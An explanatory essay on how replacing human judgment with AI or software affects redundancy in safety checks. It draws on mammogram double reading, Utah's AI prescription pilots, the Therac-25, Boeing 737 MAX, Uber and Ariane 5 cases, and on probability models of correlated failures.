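# Redundancy in safety decisions when AI replaces human judgment

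## What is redundancy, and which checks did human judgment supply?

In safety engineering, redundancy means having more than one way to get a decision right, so that one failure does not by itself cause harm. Designers of aircraft and nuclear plants build it in deliberately. In medicine and other work that depends on judgment, much of it came from people: a second doctor looked at the same scan, a pharmacist queried a dose, or a reviewer handling an appeal reversed a colleague's ruling on a reported post. AI systems now make or help make some of these decisions. One worry is that this replaces several judgments with a single fallible one. A counterargument is that the human checks were often weak, and that a machine that makes different mistakes from a person may be a better second check than another person.

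### One mammogram and the people who see it

A woman in England goes for routine breast screening, and her mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) shows a faint shadow that may or may not be cancer. Two readers judge her images before anyone decides whether to call her back, because the NHS Breast Screening Programme requires this double reading. If the readers disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides, which is called arbitration. Some services also use arbitration when both readers want to recall the woman, or when she mentioned a symptom at her appointment.

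If she is recalled, she goes to an assessment clinic, where more people check her case. Under the NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment*, staff there may take further X-ray views, usually add an ultrasound, examine her and, if they find a significant abnormality, take a needle biopsy. If the clinician in charge decides against a biopsy, a second clinician should review the case before sign-off. Several specialists review every biopsy at a meeting.

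These checks protect much better against false alarms (harmless cases that someone flags) than against misses (harmful cases that nobody flags). A woman whom the readers recall by mistake meets several people who can correct the error. If both readers pass a woman's images as normal, she gets a normal result, and probably nobody looks again until she finds a lump or comes back for her next screen, usually three years later. The second reader is therefore almost the only defence against a miss. According to the NHS Breast Screening Programme, an arbitrator can raise specificity (the share of harmless cases that readers correctly leave alone) but not sensitivity (the share of harmful cases that they flag).

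In the 99,013 screens covered by *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a second reader who did not know the first reader's opinion found 82 more cancers but also raised 530 more false alarms.

### The engineering terms, applied to the mammogram

If only one person had read the images, that reader would have been a single point of failure, meaning a part whose failure alone is enough to cause the harm. A second reader is most useful when the two are independent, meaning that one reader's failure does not make the other's more likely. English practice does not consistently ensure this independence. The screening software has an optional "blind" reading mode that hides the first reader's verdict from the second, but the paperwork that travels with the case can still reveal it.

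Even fully blind readers share the same images. If the radiographer positioned the breast badly and the tumour lies outside the frame, both readers will miss it. This is a common-cause failure, which the *Glossary of terms* from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) defines as the failure of two or more components "due to a single specific event or cause". The usual remedy is diversity, which means building checks differently, with other people, methods, data or sensors, so that they are less likely to fail together. An ultrasound scan is a more diverse check on a mammogram than a third reader of the same image. The ONR definition of redundancy covers identical back-ups as well as diverse ones, so two copies of one program would satisfy it but might add very little protection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risk, applies the same point to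 AI checks, which may fail together if they share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption.

An interlock is another kind of protection, and it needs no judgment. It physically prevents a dangerous action whatever the operator or software commands. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, shared a software error with its successor, the Therac-25, but the Therac-20's hardware interlocks limited the damage. Interlocks suit dangers that a sensor can detect, such as a beam at the wrong setting. They can't detect that a radiologist has overlooked a tumour, which is a large part of why diagnosis came to rely on people checking each other's work.

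### Four checks that people supplied

The simplest of these checks is a second person judging the same case. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed 401,682 English screens that two readers had interpreted independently. Among women who had attended screening before, 5,577 had a cancer that was found at that screen, before the next one or at the next one. Both readers flagged 2,564 of these women for recall. The first reader alone flagged 211 and the second alone flagged 338, so the second reader added about 12% to the number the first had caught. Neither flagged the remaining 2,464, but some of these cancers surfaced years later and may not have been visible at the time.

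Another kind of check comes from someone later in the process who catches the error while doing a different job. Prescriptions are the best example. PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, divides a drug's path into ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administration. If a doctor orders the wrong dose of heparin, a blood thinner that can cause bleeding, a pharmacist may catch the error before the drug leaves the pharmacy, and in a hospital a nurse usually handles the drug after that. Someone later in the process may also have evidence that the person or system making the decision lacked. A comment in Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacy trade publication, points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, while Doctronic, an AI system that renews prescriptions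 in Utah, cannot.

Downstream checks miss some errors, however. *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* covers 60 errors with injected or infused cancer drugs. Nurses stopped some of the errors that began in the pharmacy, but all 25 that began with a doctor's prescription or transcription reached the patient. The sample is small and may leave out errors that a pharmacist corrected with a phone call, but it suggests that people downstream are better able to notice a wrongly prepared bag than a wrong order that looks right.

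Variation between decision-makers also supplies redundancy. If all readers saw the same things, a second one would add nothing, and those 338 extra cancers were found only because readers differ. Variation can still look like a defect, because a woman's result should not depend on who is on shift. Screening managers try to make use of the differences, and Quinn and colleagues describe guidelines that recommend pairing readers who recall few women with readers who recall many. They also observe that AI does not have the variability of radiologists. This makes care more consistent but reduces redundancy, because a fixed program that reads the same image twice will make the same mistake twice.

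The last check is appeal or refusal. The person affected by a decision can appeal, and often knows something the decider did not. A user whose post a moderator removed can explain that it was a joke, and a patient can say that the drug made her ill once before. The person who has to carry out the decision can refuse, as when a pharmacist will not dispense a drug or a nurse will not inject it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that refusal counts only if reviewers have enough information and a practical ability to say no. Appeal misses harms that people cannot see, since a woman whose screening result is wrongly reported as normal has no reason to contest it.

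### Three arrangements that go by the name of replacement

"AI is replacing doctors" can describe at least three arrangements, which differ in what they do to these checks.

In one case, AI replaces the only human making the decision. A single doctor used to renew a repeat prescription, and now software does. This doesn't remove a second judge, because that step never had one, but it does remove the variation between doctors.

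AI can also replace one of two humans, as when a program takes the place of the second mammogram reader. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, includes a British trial from 2006 and 2007 that compared two readers with one reader helped by software that marks suspicious areas. The single reader with software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and the pair found 7.06, a difference well within chance. The single reader recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for the pair. The readers in the trial were experienced, so the result may not apply to less experienced ones.

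In the remaining arrangement, AI decides while a human watches. The timing of the human's review matters a great deal, because someone who must approve each decision in advance can stop a bad one, while someone who reviews it a week later can only limit the damage and protect the next patient.

| Arrangement | Second judge | Downstream check | Variation between deciders | Appeal or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
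| AI replaces the only human | There was none to lose | Survives | Goes, if everyone uses the same system | Survives if a person still hears appeals |
| AI replaces one of two humans | Survives as a person plus a machine | Survives | Survives among the remaining humans | Survives |
| AI decides while a human watches | Survives only if the watcher looks in time and is willing to disagree | Survives | Survives only among the watchers | Survives if the watcher can block the decision |

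The downstream column is the most stable, but only for as long as nobody automates the pharmacy as well.

A single product can pass through more than one of these arrangements. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) describes three phases in Utah's pilot of Doctronic. A physician first approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, then reviews each one soon after the system has issued it, and finally checks a random sample. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a human physician throughout. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension, objecting that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary oversight. The state declined, saying that a physician was currently reviewing every one. Both descriptions were fair, because the board was objecting to the later phases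 while the state was defending the first.

Another Utah pilot, in which software from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions, shows the drift more clearly. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. A physician then reviews every case after the fact until the pilot reaches 500 patients. From then on, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus any case with an escalation or a side effect. The pilot therefore starts with more checking than an ordinary visit to one doctor and ends with no physician reviewing most prescriptions. To move to the next stage, the company must show, among other things, 95% agreement between the AI and physicians. That is reasonable evidence that the AI is good at the task, but the agreement rate doesn't measure how serious the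 other 5% of cases are, and the physician was there to catch those cases.

### Why a more accurate decider can leave a less safe system

Redundancy concerns what happens when a decider is wrong, which that decider's accuracy does not measure. Suppose one reader misses 20 of every 100 cancers, and a second reader, no better than the first, catches half of those, so that ten are missed overall. If a program that misses only 12 replaces both readers, two more cancers are missed than before, even though the program is clearly more accurate than either reader.

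The same reasoning can favour AI. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to a laboratory-safety test whose designers judged AI models unsafe because none spotted more than 70% of hazards. A model that spots 70% would be a poor safety officer on its own. Beside a researcher who notices 80%, it would cut the share of hazards missed from 20% to 6%, provided that their errors are unrelated. The figures are illustrative, and the result depends mostly on that condition. Radpour accepts that the gain shrinks if people ignore the AI's warnings, and that the most dangerous case is when they defer to it uncritically, because then the errors coincide.

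Losing a check does not always make things worse. If the program in the mammogram example missed 5 cancers instead of 12, it would miss fewer on its own than the two readers did together. The system would then have less redundancy but miss fewer cancers, at least until the program failed in a way its tests had not covered.

### Two forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that AI decisions inherently lack redundancy, meaning that no second check will be independent enough to matter, whatever people build around the system. Supporting it would require showing that human reviewers defer to AI regardless of their training, that other AI models share the first system's errors too closely to catch them, and that nobody downstream has separate evidence. A single well-documented deployment in which a separate check regularly catches the AI's mistakes would refute it.

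The weak form is that current deployments often remove redundancy that human judgment used to provide. One example can neither establish nor refute this, because "often" is a claim about frequency. Evidence for it would be deployments that dropped a second judge or reduced monitoring, and then let through the kinds of errors the old arrangement used to stop. Evidence against it would be deployments that kept their checks or added new ones, or proof that the lost check had hardly ever caught anything. A finding that patients did just as well afterwards would not strictly refute the weak form, but it would remove most of the reason to worry about it.

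An AI system has to be compared with what people actually did. Two readers and an arbiter are the European standard for mammograms, but a single reader is the norm in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. A program that took over all the reading would therefore remove a second reader in an English clinic but not in a typical American one.

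## What happened when earlier machines lost their second check?

Engineers were replacing safety checks with software long before any program read a mammogram. Some of those changes led to deaths, and investigators later worked out which check had been removed and what it would have caught. The best-documented cases are a radiation therapy machine, an airliner and a self-driving test car. In a contrasting case, a rocket carried a complete backup computer, but the same mistake made both computers fail.

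### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator that treated cancer with a beam of electrons. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) was selling it by late 1982, and clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

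The machine had two beam modes. For shallow tumours, it used a low-current electron beam directly, and magnets swept the beam across the treatment area to spread the dose. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray mode needed roughly 100 times the current of electron mode. A turntable carried the equipment for both modes and rotated the right set into the beam's path. The obvious danger was that the machine might fire at the X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong place, so that nothing weakened or spread the beam before it reached the patient.

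The older Therac-20 guarded against this in hardware, with independent circuits that monitored the electron beam and mechanical interlocks that stopped the machine from firing if something was out of position. Its computer was added for convenience, and the machine could work without it. AECL designed the Therac-25 around a computer from the start, decided not to duplicate all the old hardware protection, and used software for much of the job. AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion but did not justify the figure.

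On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment after having a tumour removed from his back. He was due to receive 180 rads of electrons (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Most patients there had X-rays, and the operator typed "x" out of habit instead of "e" for electron. She noticed, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the other fields. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready.

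She had done all this in under eight seconds, about as long as the machine took to set its bending magnets. One software routine had already loaded the beam settings for X-rays and started setting the magnets. It was supposed to check for edits until the magnets were set, but a programming error made it check only during the first part of that time, so it missed her correction. A separate routine detected the new letter and moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam was now set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, and no part of the software compared the two settings.

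When the operator started the beam, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The display showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause, and the beam fired again. The patient was alone in a shielded room, with the video monitor unplugged and the audio monitor broken. The first shot had felt like an electric shock, and he was getting up to find help when the second hit him. He died five months later. Simulations after the accident suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads on an area about a centimetre across, or roughly 90 to 140 times the prescription.

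Three weeks after that accident, the same operator made the same quick correction when treating a man with skin cancer on his face. He died within three weeks. When AECL reproduced the fault, it measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam, compared with about 200 in a typical single dose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out most of the explanation by retracing the operator's steps with her until the error message reappeared. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

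The Therac-20 contained the same software error. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class started. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, Texas, where the error killed two men, he experimented and found that certain editing sequences triggered the problem. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from coming on, so the error had caused only maintenance problems for as long as the centre had owned the machine.

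This comparison is unusually clean because the two machines had the same bug but different barriers. It also shows that good barriers can hide the faults they protect against. Nobody had investigated the Therac-20's blown fuses closely enough to find the error, and AECL had meanwhile reused Therac-20 routines in a machine without the same protection.

Correcting the bug would not have been enough. In January 1987 a patient in Yakima, Washington, who should have received 86 rads in total, may have received 8,000 to 10,000 because of a different error. The software used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable, and zero meant that no check was needed. The counter could only hold values up to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button just as the counter rolled over.

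An independent check on the turntable would have caught this whatever the software did. A consultant had recommended one in September 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, and the Canadian radiation regulator asked for it that November, but AECL did not install it at the time. When a clinic in Vancouver added its own interlock, AECL called it redundant, meaning unnecessary, and other users disagreed. After the Tyler accidents, the company proposed a circuit that would cut the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software, but it had not yet installed the circuit when the Yakima patient was treated. It committed to a separate monitor and hardware interlock for the turntable only after Yakima. Leveson and Turner conclude that complex software will always contain another bug, so removing bugs one at a time cannot make such a machine safe.

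### What the operators could have noticed

The Therac-25 nominally still had a second check, the trained operator at its controls. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after thirty years, Leveson (2017) objects that operators cannot verify a machine's behaviour unless its designers give them some means of detecting errors. The operator at Tyler had a meaningless code and a dose reading that was far too low. The concentrated beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured radiation, so the overdose and the failure to detect it had a common cause.

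She also had good reason to ignore stoppages. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, nearly all harmless. One operator involved in an overdose testified that her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

Such reassurance made other people less likely to catch the problem. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault, and told hospitals that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Three months later, staff at Yakima saw a striped burn on a patient's hip. They considered the slotted trays that shape the beam, ruled out a reaction to chemotherapy, and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. They wrote to AECL, which replied that its machine could not have caused the burn.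 The hospital settled on "cause unknown", and its physicist later explained that nobody there had believed the accelerator could malfunction, given the claimed improvement. The staff were capable and could see the injury, but they had no independent reading of the dose, and AECL had given them a misleading safety figure.

### One sensor and two pilots on the Boeing 737 MAX

Thirty years later, a similar gap opened in aviation, a much more heavily regulated industry. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAXs with new flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives a detailed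 account.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled close to a stall. Boeing added MCAS to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, became too high. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could pull the nose back up, but the false reading remained, so MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

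Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. That version used at least two sensors, had limited power, and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. A pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the stick. In its hazard assessment for the MAX, Boeing did not rate an unwanted activation as dangerous enough to require redundant features such as a second sensor.

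The rating made sense only if the pilots were the backup. Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, using an existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. In a simulator session during development, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also kept MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so airline crews would have to diagnose a system they had never heard of while several other alarms sounded. In 2016, the company had extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on each stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much, without strengthening the backup.

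Pilots were still of some use as a check. On the day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor, and MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down on that flight too. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the flight deck's spare seat, worked out what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. This check depended on someone who had attention to spare because he was not fighting the controls. The captain then reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew, who had no third pilot, did not know how the problem had been solved.

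The repaired MCAS, which the Federal Aviation Administration approved in November 2020, compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can overcome it with the control column. Comparing two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, but leaving MCAS off is safe because a 737 MAX can fly safely without it for the rest of a flight. Two AI systems may disagree where there is no such safe option. If two programs disagree about a mammogram, doing nothing is wrong for any woman who has cancer, so someone still has to decide.

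### Many sensors and one decision system in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, had one lidar (a laser range-finder), eight radars and eleven cameras. These gave it far more ways of seeing the road than a human driver has, or than the cars some companies now build to drive on cameras alone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the system did with this information in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

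| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 seconds | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the system treats as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 seconds | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object; the predicted path alternates between standing still and driving along the next lane |
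| 2.6 seconds | The system reclassifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 seconds | She becomes an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 seconds | She is a bicycle directly in the car's path, and steering round her is no longer possible; a one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 seconds | The hold ends, an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
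| 0.02 seconds | The operator turns the wheel |
| Impact | The car is travelling at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But every reading went into one system that decided what each object was and where it would go next, and whenever that system changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Extra sensors protect against failing to detect an object, but this system failed to work out what a detected object was doing.

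Uber had included the one-second hold because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The system did not warn the operator when the hold began. After the hold, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. If a crash was unavoidable, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, leaving any further action to the operator.

The car came with a separate check, Volvo's own emergency braking, which could recognise pedestrians and cyclists using its own sensors. Uber had disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. A manufacturer's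 simulation with ideal sensors probably overstates how well the system would have performed, but an independent closed-course test with the same model of car also ended in either a miss or a much slower impact.

The other lost check was the second person in each Uber test car. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to one operator, which also let it run more cars. About five months later, the operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone, including most of the last six seconds before the crash.

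The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Unlike the operator at Tyler, she had the means to detect the error. The road was lit, nothing blocked her view, and the investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The case is evidence that people are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, a problem related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even against other evidence. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom looked at the footage, although its checks over ten months had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy.

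Uber restored both checks before it resumed testing that December. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority, and put a second person back in the car. The technical obstacles were real, but Uber overcame them within nine months after the crash.

### Ariane 5 had a backup that failed in the same way

Adding a backup may not prevent accidents like these, because the backup can fail at the same time as the original. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical guidance units, with the second running continuously so that it could take over at once if the first broke down. On the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, both shut down within a fraction of a second of each other, about 37 seconds after the engine start sequence began.

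The cause was software that the designers had reused from Ariane 4. It converted a measurement related to sideways speed into a format that could hold no number larger than 32,767. That had been enough for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different path and built up sideways speed much faster. The number did not fit, the software had no protection against this, and the unit shut itself down. The backup had failed a moment earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated an error report from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles fully to one side. The rocket veered, began to break up and destroyed itself.

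The inquiry board traced this to a habit of planning for random hardware failures. Switching to an identical backup works well when one unit's circuits burn out, because the backup's circuits are probably fine. It doesn't help with a software error, because the backup runs the same program. Ariane 5 had redundancy without diversity, so its second unit gave no protection against this fault.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

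All four cases are accidents, which makes them a biased sample. Software has replaced hardware backups in many places (Leveson mentions medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons), but a machine that loses an interlock and never hurts anyone does not get an inquiry. The cases can show how losing a check leads to harm, but not how often it does.

The closest parallel with AI is that people remove the old check because they trust the new component. That trust usually rests on a good record, which is weaker evidence than it looks. The Tyler clinic had used its Therac-25 for two years and treated more than 500 patients before its first serious accident. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent cases, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 divided by *n*, the upper limit at 95% confidence. For 500 patients, that is 0.6%,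 or about 1 in 170.

In Utah's acne-prescription pilot, a physician stops reviewing every case once the software has handled 500 patients. Even if none of those patients came to harm, the chance of a harmful mistake could, by the same calculation, still be as high as 0.6%. That risk may be acceptable for an acne cream but would not be for a blood thinner, so the number of harm-free cases required before relaxing a check should depend on how bad a failure could be.

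The rule also depends on future cases resembling past ones, and at Tyler they did not. The fault appeared only when someone edited quickly, and the operator had become quicker with practice. The conditions for the accident therefore developed while the machine was building up its good record. An AI system can have the same problem when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to see different patients.

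The comparison also holds where an organisation names a person as the backup without giving them the time or information to act. The Boeing pilots had too little of both. A clerk who must approve an AI's decision from a risk score, without seeing the case, is in much the same position as the operator with "Malfunction 54" on her screen. A radiologist checking an AI's reading is far better placed, because she has the image and can form her own opinion. The phrase "human in the loop" covers both the clerk and the radiologist, but whether a human check still works once AI is introduced depends a good deal on such differences.

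### Where the comparison is weaker

The Therac-25 failed rarely but catastrophically, whenever someone repeated a particular sequence of keystrokes. Ordinary testing was unlikely to find such a fault, so the right defence was a barrier that didn't depend on the software. Diagnostic AI often fails differently. A program that reads mammograms will miss some cancers every week among thousands of women, just as radiologists do. Researchers can count errors this common in a trial before anyone relies on the program, and a hospital can compare them with the errors of the radiologists the program would replace. There is also no interlock to restore, because no sensor can detect an overlooked tumour.

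This difference does not always favour AI. The Therac-25's victims felt the overdose immediately and some had burns within days, yet AECL took most of a year to accept that its machine was responsible. A woman whose cancer a program has missed has no immediate sign of the error. If a program began to miss more tumours after an update, it might take years for anyone to discover the extra cases. Scattered errors are easier to measure in a planned study but harder to notice in daily use. AI systems can also fail in concentrated ways, as Uber's did, and the older cases remain a good guide to those failures.

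The analogy is also weak because the Therac-20's interlocks were a much more reliable check than a second mammogram reader. They stopped the beam when the shared bug appeared, and they were not prone, as a human reader is, to fatigue or to assuming that the software was probably right. Removing them was close to a pure loss of safety. In the English screening data, the second reader added only about 12% to the cancers the first had caught. Replacing that reader gives up some safety, but a better program could plausibly make up the difference, whereas no improvement in the Therac-25's software could have given the same assurance as a working interlock.

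Tempe is arguably the most relevant case here, because Uber removed a fallible person as well as a machine. It also complicates the lesson, because the machine was the better second check. The human backup was looking at a phone, while Volvo's fairly simple automatic braking would probably have prevented the death had it been on. The braking system was valuable because it used its own sensors and rules, and did not depend on Uber's system having understood the road correctly.

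## How much is a second check worth?

The value of a second check depends on how often it fails and whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Ariane 5's identical backup gave no protection against a shared software fault. Most pairs of checks fall between that and full independence, and basic probability theory is enough to quantify how much protection they give.

### The chance that both checks miss

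When two checkers look at the same cases, the chance that both miss a harmful one is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of harmful cases that the first and second checkers miss. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss a harmful case with probability p₁p₂. The correlation between their misses is ρ (rho). It is 0 if the misses are unrelated, positive if the checkers tend to miss the same cases, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. It reaches 1 only if they miss exactly the same cases. The square root converts the correlation into a probability. It is the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how much each checker's result varies from case to case.

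In an invented example, two people who read scans each miss 20% of cancers, and an AI program misses 10%. The correlation between misses is 0.3 for two people or for a person and the AI, and 0.8 for two similar AIs. A pair acts if either member flags a scan, so it misses a cancer only when both members miss it.

| Who checks | Calculation | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| One person | | 20% |
| Two people | 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 | 8.8% |
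| One AI | | 10% |
| One person and one AI | 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.12 | 5.6% |
| Two similar AIs | 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.09 | 8.2% |

As in the simpler example earlier, replacing both people with the AI would mean more missed cancers, even though it is twice as accurate as either of them. A trial that compared the AI with one reader at a time would not show this. The best pair in the table is the AI and one person. Out of every 100 cancers, the AI misses 10, and the person catches 4.4 of those. A second AI, though twice as accurate as the person, catches only 1.8.

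These results are sensitive to ρ. If the correlation between the two people were above 0.375 instead of 0.3, they would together miss more than 10%, and the AI alone would do better. The argument that AI removes valuable redundancy therefore depends partly on the value of ρ, which has to be measured.

The assumption of independence matters even more when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered three programs that vote on an answer once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any run. If the programs fail independently, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

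### Why checkers miss the same cases without ever meeting

Two readers who never confer will still tend to miss the same cancers, because some cancers are hard for everyone to see. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this idea mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied programs that separate teams had written to the same specification, but the argument applies equally well to people.

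Each case *x* has a difficulty θ(*x*) (theta), the share of all possible checkers who would get it wrong. If two checkers are picked at random and work separately, the chance that both fail on that particular case is θ(*x*)². The average of a squared quantity always equals the square of its average plus its variance, so across all cases:

chance that both fail = (average failure rate)² + variance of difficulty

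The first term is the probability that both checks would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much cases differ in difficulty, and it can't be negative. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only if every case that arises is equally hard.

The two people in the invented example might face 600 cancers, 100 hard and 500 easy. Each person misses 70% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones, which makes 120 misses, or 20%. Both miss 49 of the hard cancers and 5 of the easy ones, a total of 54, or 9%, which is almost the same as the 8.8% in the table. If every cancer had been equally hard, both would have missed only 24.

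Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the result by noting that a first failure is evidence of a hard case. Hard cancers are a sixth of the total but more than half of the first reader's misses, so a cancer the first reader missed is probably hard. The second reader misses 45% of the cancers that the first reader missed, compared with 20% of all cancers. Blind reading can't remove the correlation that arises because some cancers are harder to detect.

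When failures are rare, a second check can lose most of its benefit if the same inputs are difficult for both checks. In a small example from Littlewood and colleagues, a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but in the example both fail on 0.37%, roughly 110 times as many. All the failures come from four unusual inputs that make up 1% of all inputs, and the second program prevents only about a third of the failures.

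In the English screening data that Quinn and colleagues analysed, the two readers' misses have a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that 0.3 is too low for two human readers. Even if half of the cancers that neither reader flagged were invisible at the time and are excluded, the correlation is about 0.7. With a correlation of 0.8, the two people in the invented example would miss 16.8% of cancers, and the AI on its own would clearly be the better choice.

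Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could capture all of this. The formula is exact for two checkers and a fixed set of cases. But ρ depends on the mix of easy and hard cases as well as on the checkers, so a value from one clinic may not hold in another.

### When a less accurate check is the better one

The Eckhardt–Lee model assumes that both checkers come from the same population, so a case is equally difficult for each. Littlewood and colleagues describe a later version for checkers of different kinds, which replaces the variance with a covariance that measures how far the cases that are hard for one kind are also hard for the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. When it is, the two checkers would do better together than checkers that fail independently.

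Among the same 600 cancers, an AI might miss 45 of the hard ones and 15 of the easy ones, or 10% in all. If it worked with one of the people, about 33 cancers, or 5.5%, would be missed by both. A second program might also miss 60 cancers, all of them easy. The person would catch 90% of those, so the pair would miss only 6, or 1%. Even if the second program missed 90 easy cancers, or 15%, making it less accurate than the first, it and the person would both miss only 9, or 1.5%, far fewer than the 33 missed with the first program.

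Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, made the same point about software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. They argued that an algorithm especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful, even if it was much worse at detecting most others. A hospital choosing a program as a second check would therefore need to know which cancers it misses as well as how many.

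Negative correlation does occur. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a test of reactor-protection programs in which some faults in one program always produced a 1 where the matching faults in the other always produced a 0, so those pairs of faults could never give the same wrong answer. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that nobody can safely assume negative correlation in a real system. They also point out that a very different checker may still be a poor second check if it fails too often overall.

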